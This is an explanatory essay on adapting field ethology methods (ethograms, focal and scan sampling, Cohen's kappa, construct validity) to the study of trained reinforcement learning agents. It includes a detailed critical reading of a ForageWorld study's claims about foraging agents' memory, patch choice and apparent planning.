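# Field-style methods for studying the behaviour of trained reinforcement learning agents

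## Field studies, trained agents and the terms used to describe them

Field-style study of reinforcement learning agents borrows its methods from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. A researcher takes software that has already learned to act by trial and error, puts it in a large or varied environment, records what it does, sorts the recordings into defined behaviours, and then changes the conditions to test explanations of what was observed. Researchers have worked this way on simulated foragers, on players of Atari games, on balloons and walking robots outdoors, and on language models that write code. The vocabulary comes from both machine learning and ethology, and some ordinary words (policy, episode, individual) have technical meanings.

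### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving a score. At each step the agent gets an observation, such as the pixels of a screen or the readings from a robot's joints. It picks an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers have attached to certain outcomes. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In most modern agents, a neural network implements the policy. As the agent acts repeatedly, training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that encode the policy, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

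One run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game, is an episode. The time-ordered record of observations, actions and environment states in that episode is a trajectory. What training usually pushes up is the average return, where the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for a little less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The factor $\gamma$ typically lies just below 1, so that a reward now outweighs the same reward a thousand steps later.

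Training is partly random. The weights start at random values, the agent chooses actions partly at random, and the environment may shuffle its layout. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Running the same code with a different seed produces different weights and sometimes different behaviour, so agents trained from different seeds count as different individuals. A trained agent is one whose weights stay fixed during the study. Many agents also have a memory that carries information forward from earlier steps, so they may act differently on a second visit to a place even though their weights are the same.

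Engineers usually follow training with a reward curve, a plot of average return against the amount of training. A rising curve shows that the agent is earning more. It does not show how. Imagine a maze whose exit, a green door, always stands in the north-east corner. One agent learns to head for green doors and another learns to head north-east. Their reward curves could be identical, because in this maze both rules lead to the same place. Move the door and the two agents part company. (Moving the door is an intervention: a change that the researcher makes to the environment, the agent or its memory in order to test a cause.)

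Averages also hide differences between episodes. A mean return of 5 could come from an agent that scores 5 every time, or from one that scores 10 in half of its episodes and nothing in the rest. The curve also doesn't separately show behaviour that the designers chose not to score, such as a detour or a long wait by a wall. Finding out how an agent solves its task requires observing what it does, and biologists have debated how to observe behaviour for decades.

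### What field biologists ask

Around the middle of the twentieth century, students of animal behaviour began leaving laboratories and captive colonies to watch unconstrained animals. *Wildlife agencies* (Rees, 2017) traces that move and the unease that came with it. In connection with a 1948 conference on field methods, the biologist J. P. Scott argued that the discipline had moved beyond the early naturalists, who watched an animal, shot it, and then speculated about what it would have done next. Others still warned against relying on anecdotes, especially a single striking case told to prove a point. The other worry was anthropomorphism. Charles Sheldon, who collected mammals in Alaska, rejected the popular belief that certain sheep stand guard while the rest graze, which he put down to faulty observation. An observer can see a sheep raise its head, but that it is on guard is a hypothesis.

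Such hypotheses are usually classified using the four problems that Tinbergen (1963) distinguished in *On aims and methods of ethology*. The question "why does it do that?" combines all four. Some apply more easily to trained agents than others.

| Problem | Asked of a singing bird | Asked of an agent that goes back to where it found food |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What sets off the song now: a hormone, the length of the day, a rival? | Which observations, and which activity inside the network, precede the turn back? |
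| Development | Did the bird learn the song, and at what age? | When in training did returning appear, and after what experience? |
| Survival value | Does singing hold a territory or attract a mate? | Does returning earn more reward than searching somewhere new? |
| Evolution | What did the song of its ancestors sound like? | Which design choices did the agent inherit from earlier agents? |

The first two rows apply to trained agents almost unchanged. The third needs care, since reward stands in for survival only during training, and a trained agent may keep a habit in a world where it no longer helps. The fourth is a loose analogy, because engineers copy and alter designs on purpose. Taborsky (2014) points out that, even in biology, the four levels are intertwined and that Tinbergen himself called his classification pragmatic rather than logical. The list helps researchers avoid mistaking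 an answer to one problem for an answer to another. For example, showing that a habit earns reward does not show what triggers it.

### The ethogram

An observer has to define behaviours before counting them. An ethogram is a catalogue of defined behaviours for labelling observations or recordings. *Evaluating enrichment approach 1*, guidance from NC3Rs, the British centre for reducing and refining the use of laboratory animals, gives a short ethogram for rodents with a new shelter in the cage. Each behaviour has a code and a definition. "Gnawing" (EG) covers biting, chewing or mouthing the shelter, and "immobile" (IM) means awake, eyes open, but still. The categories must not overlap, which is hard to achieve. For example, if a mouse climbs onto the shelter and then defecates on it, an observer might code this as either climbing or elimination. Under the guidance, everyone involved should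 do at least one dry run to find such cases before data collection starts.

Good definitions of behaviour describe movements and leave out purposes. "Head forward" is safer than "threat", because whether the movement is a threat still has to be established. Some definitions need an arbitrary threshold, such as licking the bars more than five times in thirty seconds, which does no harm as long as the threshold is explicit. Likewise, for software agents, "visits the same location three times within 100 steps" is a better label than "searches" or "gets confused", because two people can apply it consistently and it doesn't assume an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

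Counts and durations can give opposite pictures of the same recording. In an example from NC3Rs, an animal shows one incident of aggression and a couple of incidents of play. The counts look benign, but the one fight filled 90% of the session. An animal's time budget is the share of time it spends on each activity. Even a correct budget can be interpreted in more than one way. If an animal moves more after a shelter is added, it could be exploring confidently or it could be agitated.

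### Whom to watch, and when

Observers cannot record everything a troop of baboons does, so they have to choose what to record and how. *Recording methods* (Bateson, 2012) divides these choices into sampling rules, which specify which subjects to watch and when, and recording rules, which specify how to note what they do. The classic treatment is *Observational Study of Behavior* (Altmann, 1974), by a primatologist who studied wild baboons in Kenya. She mainly argues that each sampling method can be used to answer only certain kinds of question, and that observers often pick a method without noticing that they are making a choice.

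The most common method is to note whatever catches the eye, which Altmann calls ad libitum sampling. It is the worst method for counting because it favours conspicuous behaviour. If such notes contain more aggression by males than by females, males may be more aggressive, or their fights may just be louder. Altmann and her husband had found a midday peak in baboon social behaviour, and they suggested that it might have arisen because they were more likely to take their midday break when nothing interesting was happening. Other researchers had tried to correct ad libitum notes by weighting each animal according to how often it was visible, but Altmann showed that this could make matters worse. A subordinate male may be in plain view all day and hide only to mate, so a correction based on his general visibility doesn't account for the matings that observers miss. Altmann would use ad libitum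 notes only to record rare events and to find ideas to test later.

In focal sampling, the observer follows one individual for a set period and records every occurrence of the chosen behaviours and how long the animal was in view. This yields rates, durations and sequences, and Altmann recommends it for most purposes. One weakness is that the animal may be out of view more often during particular behaviours. Another is that choosing the nearest visible individual to follow reintroduces the bias that the method should remove. The observer also records little about what the rest of the group was doing at the same moment.

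In scan sampling, the observer notes what each member of the group is doing at preset moments, and the share of scans that contain an activity estimates the share of time spent on it. Altmann and her husband needed 45 to 60 seconds to scan about 40 baboons. Scans record states, such as sitting or feeding, but miss nearly all brief events. A scan taken every five minutes will hardly ever coincide with a one-second alarm call. An observer who watches the more interesting animals for longer also spoils the scan, because it becomes a series of short focal samples of unknown length.

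One further method deserves attention because it is so easy to reinvent. In one-zero sampling the observer divides time into intervals and marks only whether a behaviour occurred at least once in each. Altmann's summary table lists its recommended uses as "None". The score mixes how often a behaviour happens with how long it lasts, and measures neither. There is a partial rescue for brief events. If they occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, then the chance that an interval of length $t$ contains none of them is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and an observer who finds $n$ empty intervals out of $N$ can estimate

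$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(n/N)}{t}.$$

If 60 out of 100 minutes are empty, the estimate is 0.51 events per minute, whereas counting each marked minute as one event would give 0.40. But the formula assumes that one event doesn't affect the likelihood of the next, and much behaviour comes in bouts.

Anyone who reads a software agent's log and records only whether a behaviour occurred is using one-zero sampling, with the whole episode as the interval. Longer episodes give the behaviour more chances to occur, so an agent may score higher simply because it ran for longer.

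### When two observers agree

An ethogram is only useful if different people apply it alike. The obvious check is to have two observers label the same clips independently and count how often they agree. For rare behaviours this figure is misleadingly high, because two people who mostly write "no" will agree most of the time whatever they see. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

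where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ the proportion to expect by chance, given how often each observer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two observers each mark a behaviour in 10% of clips and agree on 90% of clips. If they had marked clips at random at that rate, they would both have marked 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) and both left 81% unmarked (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

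If two observers each mark the behaviour in 100 of 1,000 clips, but only 50 of those clips are the same, they agree on 90% of clips. Their kappa is a mediocre 0.44, because when one observer reports the behaviour, the other confirms it only half the time. A third observer who marked nothing would also agree with either of them on 90% of clips, but with a kappa of 0. If the behaviour were common, with each observer marking half of the clips, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

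The second observer can be a model judge, a language model that labels or scores recorded behaviour against a written rubric. In studies of language-model agents, model judges often do most of the labelling, and researchers can compare their labels with a human's in the same way.

High agreement between observers does not guarantee accurate observation, whatever formula is used to calculate agreement. Altmann noticed that one-zero scores produce high agreement partly because they are crude. If a mother glances at her infant three times in an interval, two observers will agree as long as each saw at least one glance, whereas an exact count would reveal that one of them missed two. Two people trained on the same definition may also both mark every raised head as "vigilance" and reach a kappa near 1, even if raised heads do not indicate vigilance. Consistent labelling is necessary but far from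 sufficient for construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after.

### The laboratory alternative

In the study of animal minds, ethologists observe animals in their natural environments, while comparative psychologists build controlled tests that isolate a single ability. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) draws this distinction and adopts the psychologists' approach. It introduces a simulated arena where researchers can give trained agents the kind of problem that psychologists set for animals. A later paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), calls the arena a "virtual laboratory". The arena's test battery holds 900 tasks in ten categories of cognition. The organisers of a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, initially kept these tasks hidden, so entrants had to train agents for problems they had not seen.

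According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which describes a successor environment, even the best entries did significantly worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. Those results are several years old and don't show what current systems could do. They do illustrate the value of a battery, which gives every agent the same problems so that scores can be compared between agents, and even between an agent and a child.

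The battery cannot show that its categories measure what their names suggest. An agent might pass an "internal modelling" task without an internal model if a simpler rule, such as continuing in the same direction, would also have led it to the food. This is a question of construct validity, and answering it requires examining the agent's trajectories. The battery may also be limited in ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour under study conditions matches behaviour in the setting of interest. A short task with one correct outcome may reveal little about how an agent divides its time when it has several things to do and no one has defined where the problem begins. For this reason, some researchers prefer open settings like ForageWorld, a large simulated world in which agents look for food.

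Altmann described the same trade-off in animal research as one between internal validity (whether a study has ruled out other explanations within its own sample) and external validity (whether its conclusions hold elsewhere). Laboratory researchers had attended to internal validity and neglected external validity, while field workers had done the reverse. She thought this split was avoidable, because biologists were already running experiments in the field and a well-chosen sampling rule eliminates rival explanations without any intervention by the researcher.

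Simulation makes the compromise even easier, because a researcher can let an agent roam, notice a habit, and then test it in the same world by moving one object.

### Machine behaviour

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), an article in *Nature*, is the best-known proposal to treat software as a subject for the behavioural sciences. It sets out a research agenda that includes computer science and extends beyond it, organised around Tinbergen's questions about function, mechanism, development and evolutionary history. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan asked why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms, then recruited 22 co-authors from fields as far apart as robotics, economics and evolutionary biology.

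The programme is much wider than the study of trained agents. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* lists two aims for Rahwan's research centre: to learn how intelligent machines behave, including when they interact with people, and to learn how people perceive that behaviour. Watching a simulated forager falls under the first aim, but outside the part about interaction with people.

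The programme also did not come with a method. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds on it and on several later proposals, and describes these forerunners as largely conceptual or programmatic. That seems fair, since a list of good questions is not a procedure for sampling ten thousand episodes or deciding when a label is justified. The older literature on baboons is more directly useful for those tasks.

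### What changes when the subject is software

Altmann found that two observers using about 60 categories of social behaviour were near the limit of their capacity when they took one 15-minute focal sample an hour. A simulator can log every observation, action and environment state, so the record has no gaps from observer fatigue or from subjects moving out of sight. It can also log the network's internal activity. A researcher can then train a decoder, a simple model that predicts a variable such as the agent's position from that activity, to find out whether the activity contains information about the variable.

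Researchers can also pause and copy a software episode. They can save it at step 400, make two copies, move the food in one, and let both continue. The copies are identical up to that point, so any later difference beyond chance must come from moving the food. Field biologists cannot replay events this way with a living animal. Researchers can also study Tinbergen's question about development by saving an agent's weights at different stages of training and comparing how it behaves with each set.

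Exact replay, however, requires control over every source of randomness, and small numerical differences between computers can make two runs diverge. Companies that serve language models over the internet may not offer that control. An outdoor robot's software can be copied, but the wind will differ between runs. Copies can also mislead statistically, because a thousand episodes from one trained network are all observations of a single individual and give little evidence about what a second seed would have produced.

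Even when every episode is recorded, a researcher still has to choose which of the ten thousand to watch. Choosing those with a record score or a spectacular crash is ad libitum sampling, with the bias that Altmann described. Drawing episodes at random takes almost no effort, so researchers have less excuse for skipping it than field observers in Kenya had.

The field workers in Rees's history wanted to see what animals did without human interference. A trained agent has no wild state, because people built its body, its reward and usually its world. The nearest equivalents are the environment it trained in and the setting where somebody intends to use it, which can differ greatly. Anyone claiming ecological validity therefore has to specify the setting.

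### Why language-model agents belong here

A language model on its own produces text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic language model as the model plus a harness, the software that builds its prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and feeds the results back in. With a harness, the model can open files, run programs and react to what happens, so the terms from reinforcement learning apply fairly directly. An observation is whatever text the harness supplies, an action is a command or a message, and an episode is one run at a task. The trajectory is the transcript plus the record of what changed on the computer.

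Reinforcement learning is also part of how developers make these systems. They first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then typically train it on examples of good answers, and finally with rewards, which may come from human preferences or from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. This last stage is similar enough to training a game-playing agent that it raises the same questions. For example, a coding agent can pass its tests in more than one way, and researchers can't tell which way it used from the pass rate alone.

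Foragers and coding agents differ in the possible causes of their habits. A forager that starts with random weights and learns only from reward gets its habits from that reward, its network design and its environment. A coding agent that apologises or writes long comments may have picked up the habit from pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning, an instruction in its prompt or the harness. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that agent behaviour emerges from the model, the surrounding system and the situation together. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it.

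A habit observed in a coding agent cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning just because reinforcement learning was the last stage of training. The direct test would compare copies of the model saved before and after that stage, using the same harness, prompts and tasks. Usually only developers have these copies, but an outsider can still change the harness or rewrite the prompt and see whether the habit persists. This narrows the list of causes but does not separate the effects of the different training stages.

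## Foraging agents recorded in a large simulated world

Simulated foragers are a simpler first case than coding agents because their habits have fewer possible sources. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained foragers to survive in ForageWorld, logged what they did at every step, and analysed the logs with methods that neuroscientists and ethologists use on animals. They concluded that the agents explore in an orderly way, remember where food was, weigh several factors when choosing where to go next, and do something like planning. The evidence for memory is good, but the evidence for planning is much weaker.

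### The arena

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, a survival game built as a benchmark for reinforcement learning. The ForageWorld arena is a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena at a time.

The agent eats cows, which appear at fixed points, drift away from them and disappear when eaten, so a patch where the agent has just fed has little food for a while. It drinks from lakes, which never run dry. Predators appear near the food, more of them at night, and chase the agent when they see it. The agent has four internal levels: health, food, drink and energy. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce its health, and the episode ends when health reaches zero. Only sleep restores energy. The agent can't move while asleep, and it can't fall asleep until its energy has dropped below half.

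Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena, so an agent can't store the location of a lake in its weights during training and use it later. It has to keep anything it learns about the current arena in its memory. An episode can last up to 100,000 steps, though even highly competent agents usually die before that.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried caps of 48, 72 and 108 cows in this world and chose the one that led competent agents both to leave patches and to return to them. They also tried three arena sizes and kept the largest, which placed the greatest demands on navigation and memory. Field biologists similarly pick sites where animals reliably show the behaviour they want to study. Because the researchers chose the cap partly to produce revisits, the fact that agents revisit patches isn't much of a discovery, and how they do it is more interesting.

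### What the agents earn reward for

At every step the agent receives a reward that depends on whether each of its four levels is above or below 5, about half of the maximum:

$$R = 0.1 \times (1 + s_{\text{health}} + s_{\text{food}} + s_{\text{drink}} + s_{\text{energy}})$$

Each $s$ is +1 when its level is above 5, −1 when it is below 5, and 0 when it is exactly 5. With all four levels above 5, the reward is 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5. With three above and one below, it is 0.1 × (1 + 3 − 1) = 0.3. Two above and two below gives 0.1, and one above and three below gives a negative reward of −0.1.

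Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent receives positive reward only when all four resources are above the threshold, but this is false under their own formula. Their appendix refers back to the formula without offering another version, so training probably used the formula, though only the code could confirm this.

Sleep makes the difference larger than it looks. The agents slept on about 26% of steps, and each sleep had to begin with energy below half. The formula reduces an agent's reward by 0.2 per step until its energy recovers, whereas the description in words would remove the positive reward entirely. Under the formula, even an agent whose water level stayed just below the threshold for its whole life would collect 60% of the maximum. It mostly rewards staying alive in reasonable condition. It has no term for exploring, mapping the arena or returning to a patch, so if agents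 do these things, it is because they help with survival or because something else in the training encourages them.

### The agent and its training

The agent's network has a recurrent core, which carries information from one step to the next. The core is a gated recurrent unit, a standard type, and its hidden state of 512 numbers is the agent's entire memory. At each step, the network updates the hidden state using its previous values and the new observation, then computes the next action from the updated state.

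Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. PPO is model-free, meaning it adjusts the policy directly without building a world model, which would predict what the environment will do next and could let an agent try out actions before taking them. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, spread over 1,024 arenas running in parallel. One training iteration covered 64 steps in each arena, or 65,536 steps in total, so a full run took about 46,000 iterations. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counted for 37% of an immediate one and a reward 300 steps ahead for about 5%.

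Simmons-Edler and colleagues made two additions to this standard method. One was pruning the network to make it about as sparse as a biological brain. In the baseline configuration, software began removing the weakest connections at iteration 20,000, with a target of removing 90% of all connections.

The other was an extra task. At each step the network also had to output its own position relative to where the episode began, and training penalised the squared error:

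$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position and $p_t$ the true one. Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, and many animals do some version of it. The agent's observations don't include $p_t$; the simulator supplies it as a training target. The penalty had a weight of only 0.025 in the total training objective, but much of the dispute about planning depends on it.

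### What went into the log

At each step the simulator recorded the 512 numbers of the hidden state and 33 other variables. These included the action, the four internal levels and the timers that govern them, the agent's true and predicted positions, the light level, the distance to the nearest cow and to the nearest predator of each type, and the tools the agent had made. They also included the network's value output (how much future reward it predicts) and the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over the possible actions). All behavioural analyses used arenas that the agents had not seen in training, and the weights were fixed, so if an agent behaves differently late in an episode, the cause is its memory, its bodily state or its surroundings rather than further learning.

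This is a perfect focal sample by Altmann's standards, because one subject is in view for its whole life. Labelling is also easy, because the simulator defines eating, drinking and sleeping as events, so observers cannot disagree about them. The agents ate about once every 95 steps and drank about three times as often. Researchers still have to use judgement to decide what counts as a patch, a visit or a choice.

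The researchers could not log the exact locations of all trees, rocks and lakes, so they could not study in detail whether agents steer by landmarks.

### Loops, then returns

Several of the measures describe how an agent uses space. Distance from the starting point, early and late in an episode, shows how far it ranges. The variance of its direction of travel shows whether it keeps to one side of the arena. Occupancy entropy shows how evenly it spreads its time. If $p_i$ is the share of time that the agent spends on square $i$, then

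$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

An agent that never moves has an entropy of 0 bits. One that divides its time equally among four squares scores 2 bits, and one that spends 70% of its time on one square and 10% on each of three others scores about 1.36. Entropy does not measure the order of visits, so an agent that circles the same four squares gets the same score as one that wanders among them at random. The researchers therefore also had to look at the paths.

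In a new arena, a trained agent walks out from its starting point and back in a loop, then sets off in another direction, and the loops widen until they cover most of the arena. After that it travels mostly between food patches it has already found, by fairly direct routes, but still explores somewhat. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, write that they hadn't expected this pattern, because nothing in the reward encourages exploration, and that they found it only by segmenting paths tens of thousands of steps long.

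They compare the loops with the search paths of desert ants that have lost their nest and of bees on their first flights from the hive. The comparison is qualitative, with animal paths drawn next to agent paths from episodes that the researchers describe as representative. The resemblance is a decent reason to look further, but it isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. There may be a simpler explanation, since an agent that starts in the middle of a walled arena, explores in all directions and keeps coming back to the first lake it found would also draw loops. Measuring the loops over a random sample of episodes and checking what lies at the point of return would help to distinguish between these explanations.

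Simmons-Edler and colleagues used an algorithm to group the agents' movements into three states, based on step size and turning angle over a moving window of seven steps. The states correspond to short-, mid- and long-range movement. A second method identified the variables that best predict a switch between states, which were food level, nearby cows, predators and error in the predicted position. Short-range movement clustered around eating, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. This approach has the advantage of producing an ethogram automatically, with states defined by movement alone. The researchers suggest that the mid-range state may be "evasive or scanning behavior", but that is their interpretation.

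The case for memory rests mainly on an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. Agents with an ordinary feedforward network, which responds only to the current observation, got stuck walking in small local loops and died much sooner. Shrinking the recurrent core from 512 units to 64 also hurt performance badly. So the agents need to carry information forward, and they need a fair amount of capacity to do it. (A different ablation concerns predators. Agents that could not injure them moved in much the same way and lived about as long, so the learned defence is mostly to keep away.)

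Agents that could see only the squares in front of them learned faster at first than the others and ended with similar reward. They also travelled far from their starting point earlier in training and searched nearby ground more densely, which a comparison of final scores would have missed. The behavioural data for these agents cover only the early and middle parts of training, so it isn't clear how much of the difference lasted.

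### An abrupt change in mid-training

The researchers used saved copies of the network from different stages of training to ask Tinbergen's question about development. Early on, agents followed a strategy the researchers call "fishing", staying in place near the starting point for long periods. Around iteration 20,000, agents abruptly began travelling farther, both when exploring and when revisiting, making tools far more often, and balancing food against water more effectively. Their defence against predators also began to improve, but more gradually. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret these changes as the start of a higher level of strategy.

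But iteration 20,000 is also when pruning started. The researchers chose that point because baseline agents were performing reasonably by then but still improving, so the agents' skill could plausibly have jumped around that time without pruning. Removing most of a network's connections could also change what an agent does. The researchers report that pruned and unpruned agents ended up performing about equally well, which suggests that pruning had little effect on final performance but is weak evidence about why behaviour changed when it did. One could test this by starting pruning at iteration 10,000 in some agents and never pruning others, then checking whether the change in behaviour happens at a different time.

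The timing is also approximate. The researchers logged data every 2,048 iterations, or about 22 times in a run, so a change that looks sudden on the plot could have taken a couple of thousand iterations, which is well over 100 million steps of experience.

### Which patch next?

Once an agent knows several food patches, it has to go to one of them. To find out what influences the choice, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a generalized linear model, here a logistic regression. They went through the log, found each time an agent ate at a patch it had visited before, and treated the moment 50 steps earlier as the moment of choice. Each patch then counted as chosen (1) or not chosen (0). The model predicts the probability $p$ that a patch is the chosen one from what had happened there on earlier visits:

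$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{agent}} + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_7 x_7$$

The seven $x$ values describe the patch's history, and each has its own weight $\beta$. The term $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ allows for differences between the five agents in their overall rate of choosing. The model used 7,978 observations.

A coefficient is easier to understand as a multiplier on the odds. If a patch has even odds of being chosen and the number of cows seen there goes up by one unit, the odds become 1.70 to 1, a probability of 63%. The standard errors are nearly the same for all seven variables, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the variables so that one unit is one standard deviation.

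| What had happened at the patch | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time since the last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 |
| More cows seen | 0.531 | 1.70 |
| Larger error in the agent's predicted position | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| More encounters with predators | −0.093 | 0.91 |
| More eating | −0.080 | 0.92 |
| Longer stay | −0.064 | 0.94 |
| More drinking | 0.007 | 1.01 (not significant) |

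The two largest effects were that agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and to patches where they had seen many cows. The other effects are small, though all except drinking are statistically significant. Most make sense, such as avoiding patches with predators or patches where the agent has already eaten most of the food. The researchers describe a mild preference for patches with longer stays in a caption, but the coefficient is negative, which would mean a mild preference for shorter stays.

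Overall, the model predicts the choices only slightly better than a coin toss. The reported log-likelihood is −5,019.4, and dividing it by 7,978 and taking the exponential gives 0.53, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the observed choices. A coin toss would score 0.50. As seems to be the case here, a model fitted to thousands of observations can establish beyond doubt that a preference exists and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

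The list of variables also omits distance. An agent moves at most one square per step, so a patch it left 30 steps ago can't be more than 30 squares away, and recently visited patches tend to be close. The definition of a choice adds to this bias toward close patches. If an agent eats at a patch 50 steps after the supposed moment of choice, that patch was within 50 squares at that moment, while the patches it didn't choose could have been anywhere in the arena. An agent that simply went to the nearest food it knew of would therefore appear to prefer recently visited patches. It might also appear to prefer patches with many cows, if cows tend to gather where the agent spends its time.

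The researchers checked whether the seven variables overlap too much for the model to separate their effects, and found no problem. This check can't detect a variable missing from the model. Elsewhere they list proximity among the factors that influence revisiting, so adding it to the choice model would be an obvious next step.

The third variable in the table needs care for a different reason. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call it "uncertainty" and describe the agents' exploration as uncertainty-driven. What they measured is the error in the predicted position, meaning the distance between the network's output and the truth. The output consists of two coordinates, with no indication of confidence, and the agent never observes its true position while foraging. A large error is something the researchers can see and the agent, as far as the measurement goes, cannot. Maybe the hidden state does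 contain some signal of reliability that tracks the error, but one would have to look for it. As things stand this is a problem of construct validity. In the 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the preference showed up only "in some runs", a detail that a single model fitted to all five agents hides, because it gives them all the same weights. (Five is in any case a small number for claims about what such agents do in general.)

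None of this undermines the finding that the choices depend on what happened earlier. But it is still unclear how much of an agent's history affects them, and whether a rule as simple as "nearest patch with cows" would do about as well.

### Reading position from the network

The remaining analysis looks inside the network, to find out whether the hidden state contains information about where the agent has been and where it will go. It works like this. Take the hidden state at each step of an episode and pair it with the agent's position some fixed number of steps later, say 50. Fit a linear formula that predicts the position from the hidden state:

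$$\hat{Y}_{t+50} = A h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of 512 numbers, $A$ is a 2 × 512 table of weights with one row for each coordinate, and $b$ is a pair of constants. The same procedure is then repeated for 20 steps, 100 steps and so on, forwards and backwards in time, with a new decoder for each interval.

Some of the 512 units stay inactive for entire episodes, and ordinary regression can assign wild weights in that situation. The researchers used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error:

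$$\sum_t \lVert Y_{t+\Delta t} - (A h_t + b) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The researchers fitted each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%. Hidden states at neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so with a random split of steps, a decoder could have scored well by matching each test step to a near-copy in its training data.

The decoders did better than the baseline for intervals of up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions when position was measured relative to the starting point (allocentric coordinates). They improved over the course of training and worked somewhat better in pruned networks. A single decoder also worked across many arenas for the same agent, which makes sense because every arena has the same size and orientation. The decoders did no better than chance when position was measured relative to the agent's own body (egocentric coordinates).

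In the study's most important ablation, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without the extra task of predicting their own position, and decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. PPO and the survival reward alone had not produced a hidden state from which a linear decoder could read position. The abstract's statement that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics" is therefore hard to accept without qualification. The behaviour may well be emergent, but position could be decoded because the researchers had trained the agents to predict it.

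### Do the agents plan?

Planning ordinarily means working out where different actions would lead and choosing on that basis. Simmons-Edler and colleagues often use softer terms, such as "planning-like" and "implicit planning", but they present the result as challenging the view that sophisticated planning requires a world model.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their case for planning on both behaviour and decoding. The agents take direct routes to patches that they found earlier, and choose among patches according to several aspects of their history. Future position can be decoded from the hidden state, although the network is never trained to predict the future (the extra task concerns only the current position), and the decoding improves as the agents become more competent. In the 2026 article, they call the decoding result "a strong indicator of planning". Their case depends almost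 entirely on this result because, as they concede, behaviour alone can hardly distinguish a planning agent from one that doesn't plan. An agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding from moment to moment on the basis of memory, or applying a simple heuristic.

These results are not enough to show that the agent plans. Anyone who knows a thrown ball's position and velocity can predict where it will be a second later, although the ball has no plan. An agent halfway along a straight walk is predictable in the same way. Its hidden state contains its current position, because of the extra task, and very likely its recent direction of travel. Together these are a good guide to where it will be 50 steps later.

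The current position alone might be enough to beat the baseline. The researchers built the baseline from the average distance that an agent moves, so it should be close to the error from guessing that the agent stays where it is. A better guess is possible without knowing the agent's intentions. These agents live in a walled arena and keep returning to the middle, so an agent near the edge is likely to be closer to the centre later on. Suppose that along one axis the agent's position has variance $\sigma^2$ around the starting point, and that its positions now and 50 steps later have correlation $\rho$. Guessing that the agent stays put gives an average squared error of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Guessing that it will be at $\rho$ times its current distance from the start gives $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$, which is always smaller when $\rho$ is below 1. With $\rho = 0.6$ the two errors are $0.80\sigma^2$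 and $0.64\sigma^2$, so the second guess has a typical error about 11% lower. A linear decoder given only the current position would learn to make this second guess.

The decoders may not work that way, but beating the baseline isn't enough to rule it out. A fairer test would compare the hidden state with a predictor given the agent's true position, recent movements and view. Only the accuracy that the hidden state adds beyond that predictor could be evidence of a plan.

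The failure of the egocentric decoders fits the sceptical reading, at least loosely. A plan to walk to a patch 20 squares to the left involves a displacement from the agent's present location, which is the sort of quantity the decoders couldn't recover. But the information could still be present in a form these decoders miss, because converting a displacement into body-centred coordinates means rotating it by the agent's heading, and a linear formula can't do that for every heading at once.

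Simmons-Edler and colleagues report in their appendix that removing the extra task "had little effect on observed movement patterns". Agents without a readable position moved around the arena in much the same way as agents with one. If planning was supposed to explain this movement, the readable position looks unnecessary for it. But removing the task did reduce performance in large arenas, though not in small ones, so the position signal may contribute something that the movement measures miss. Agents trained without the task may also still encode position, but nonlinearly. The reports don't entirely agree, either. In the 2026 article, the same research group writes that the extra task "induces complex, animal-like behavior", which is difficult to reconcile with little effect on movement. Directly comparing the loops, revisits and patch choices of the two kinds of agent would clear this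 up.

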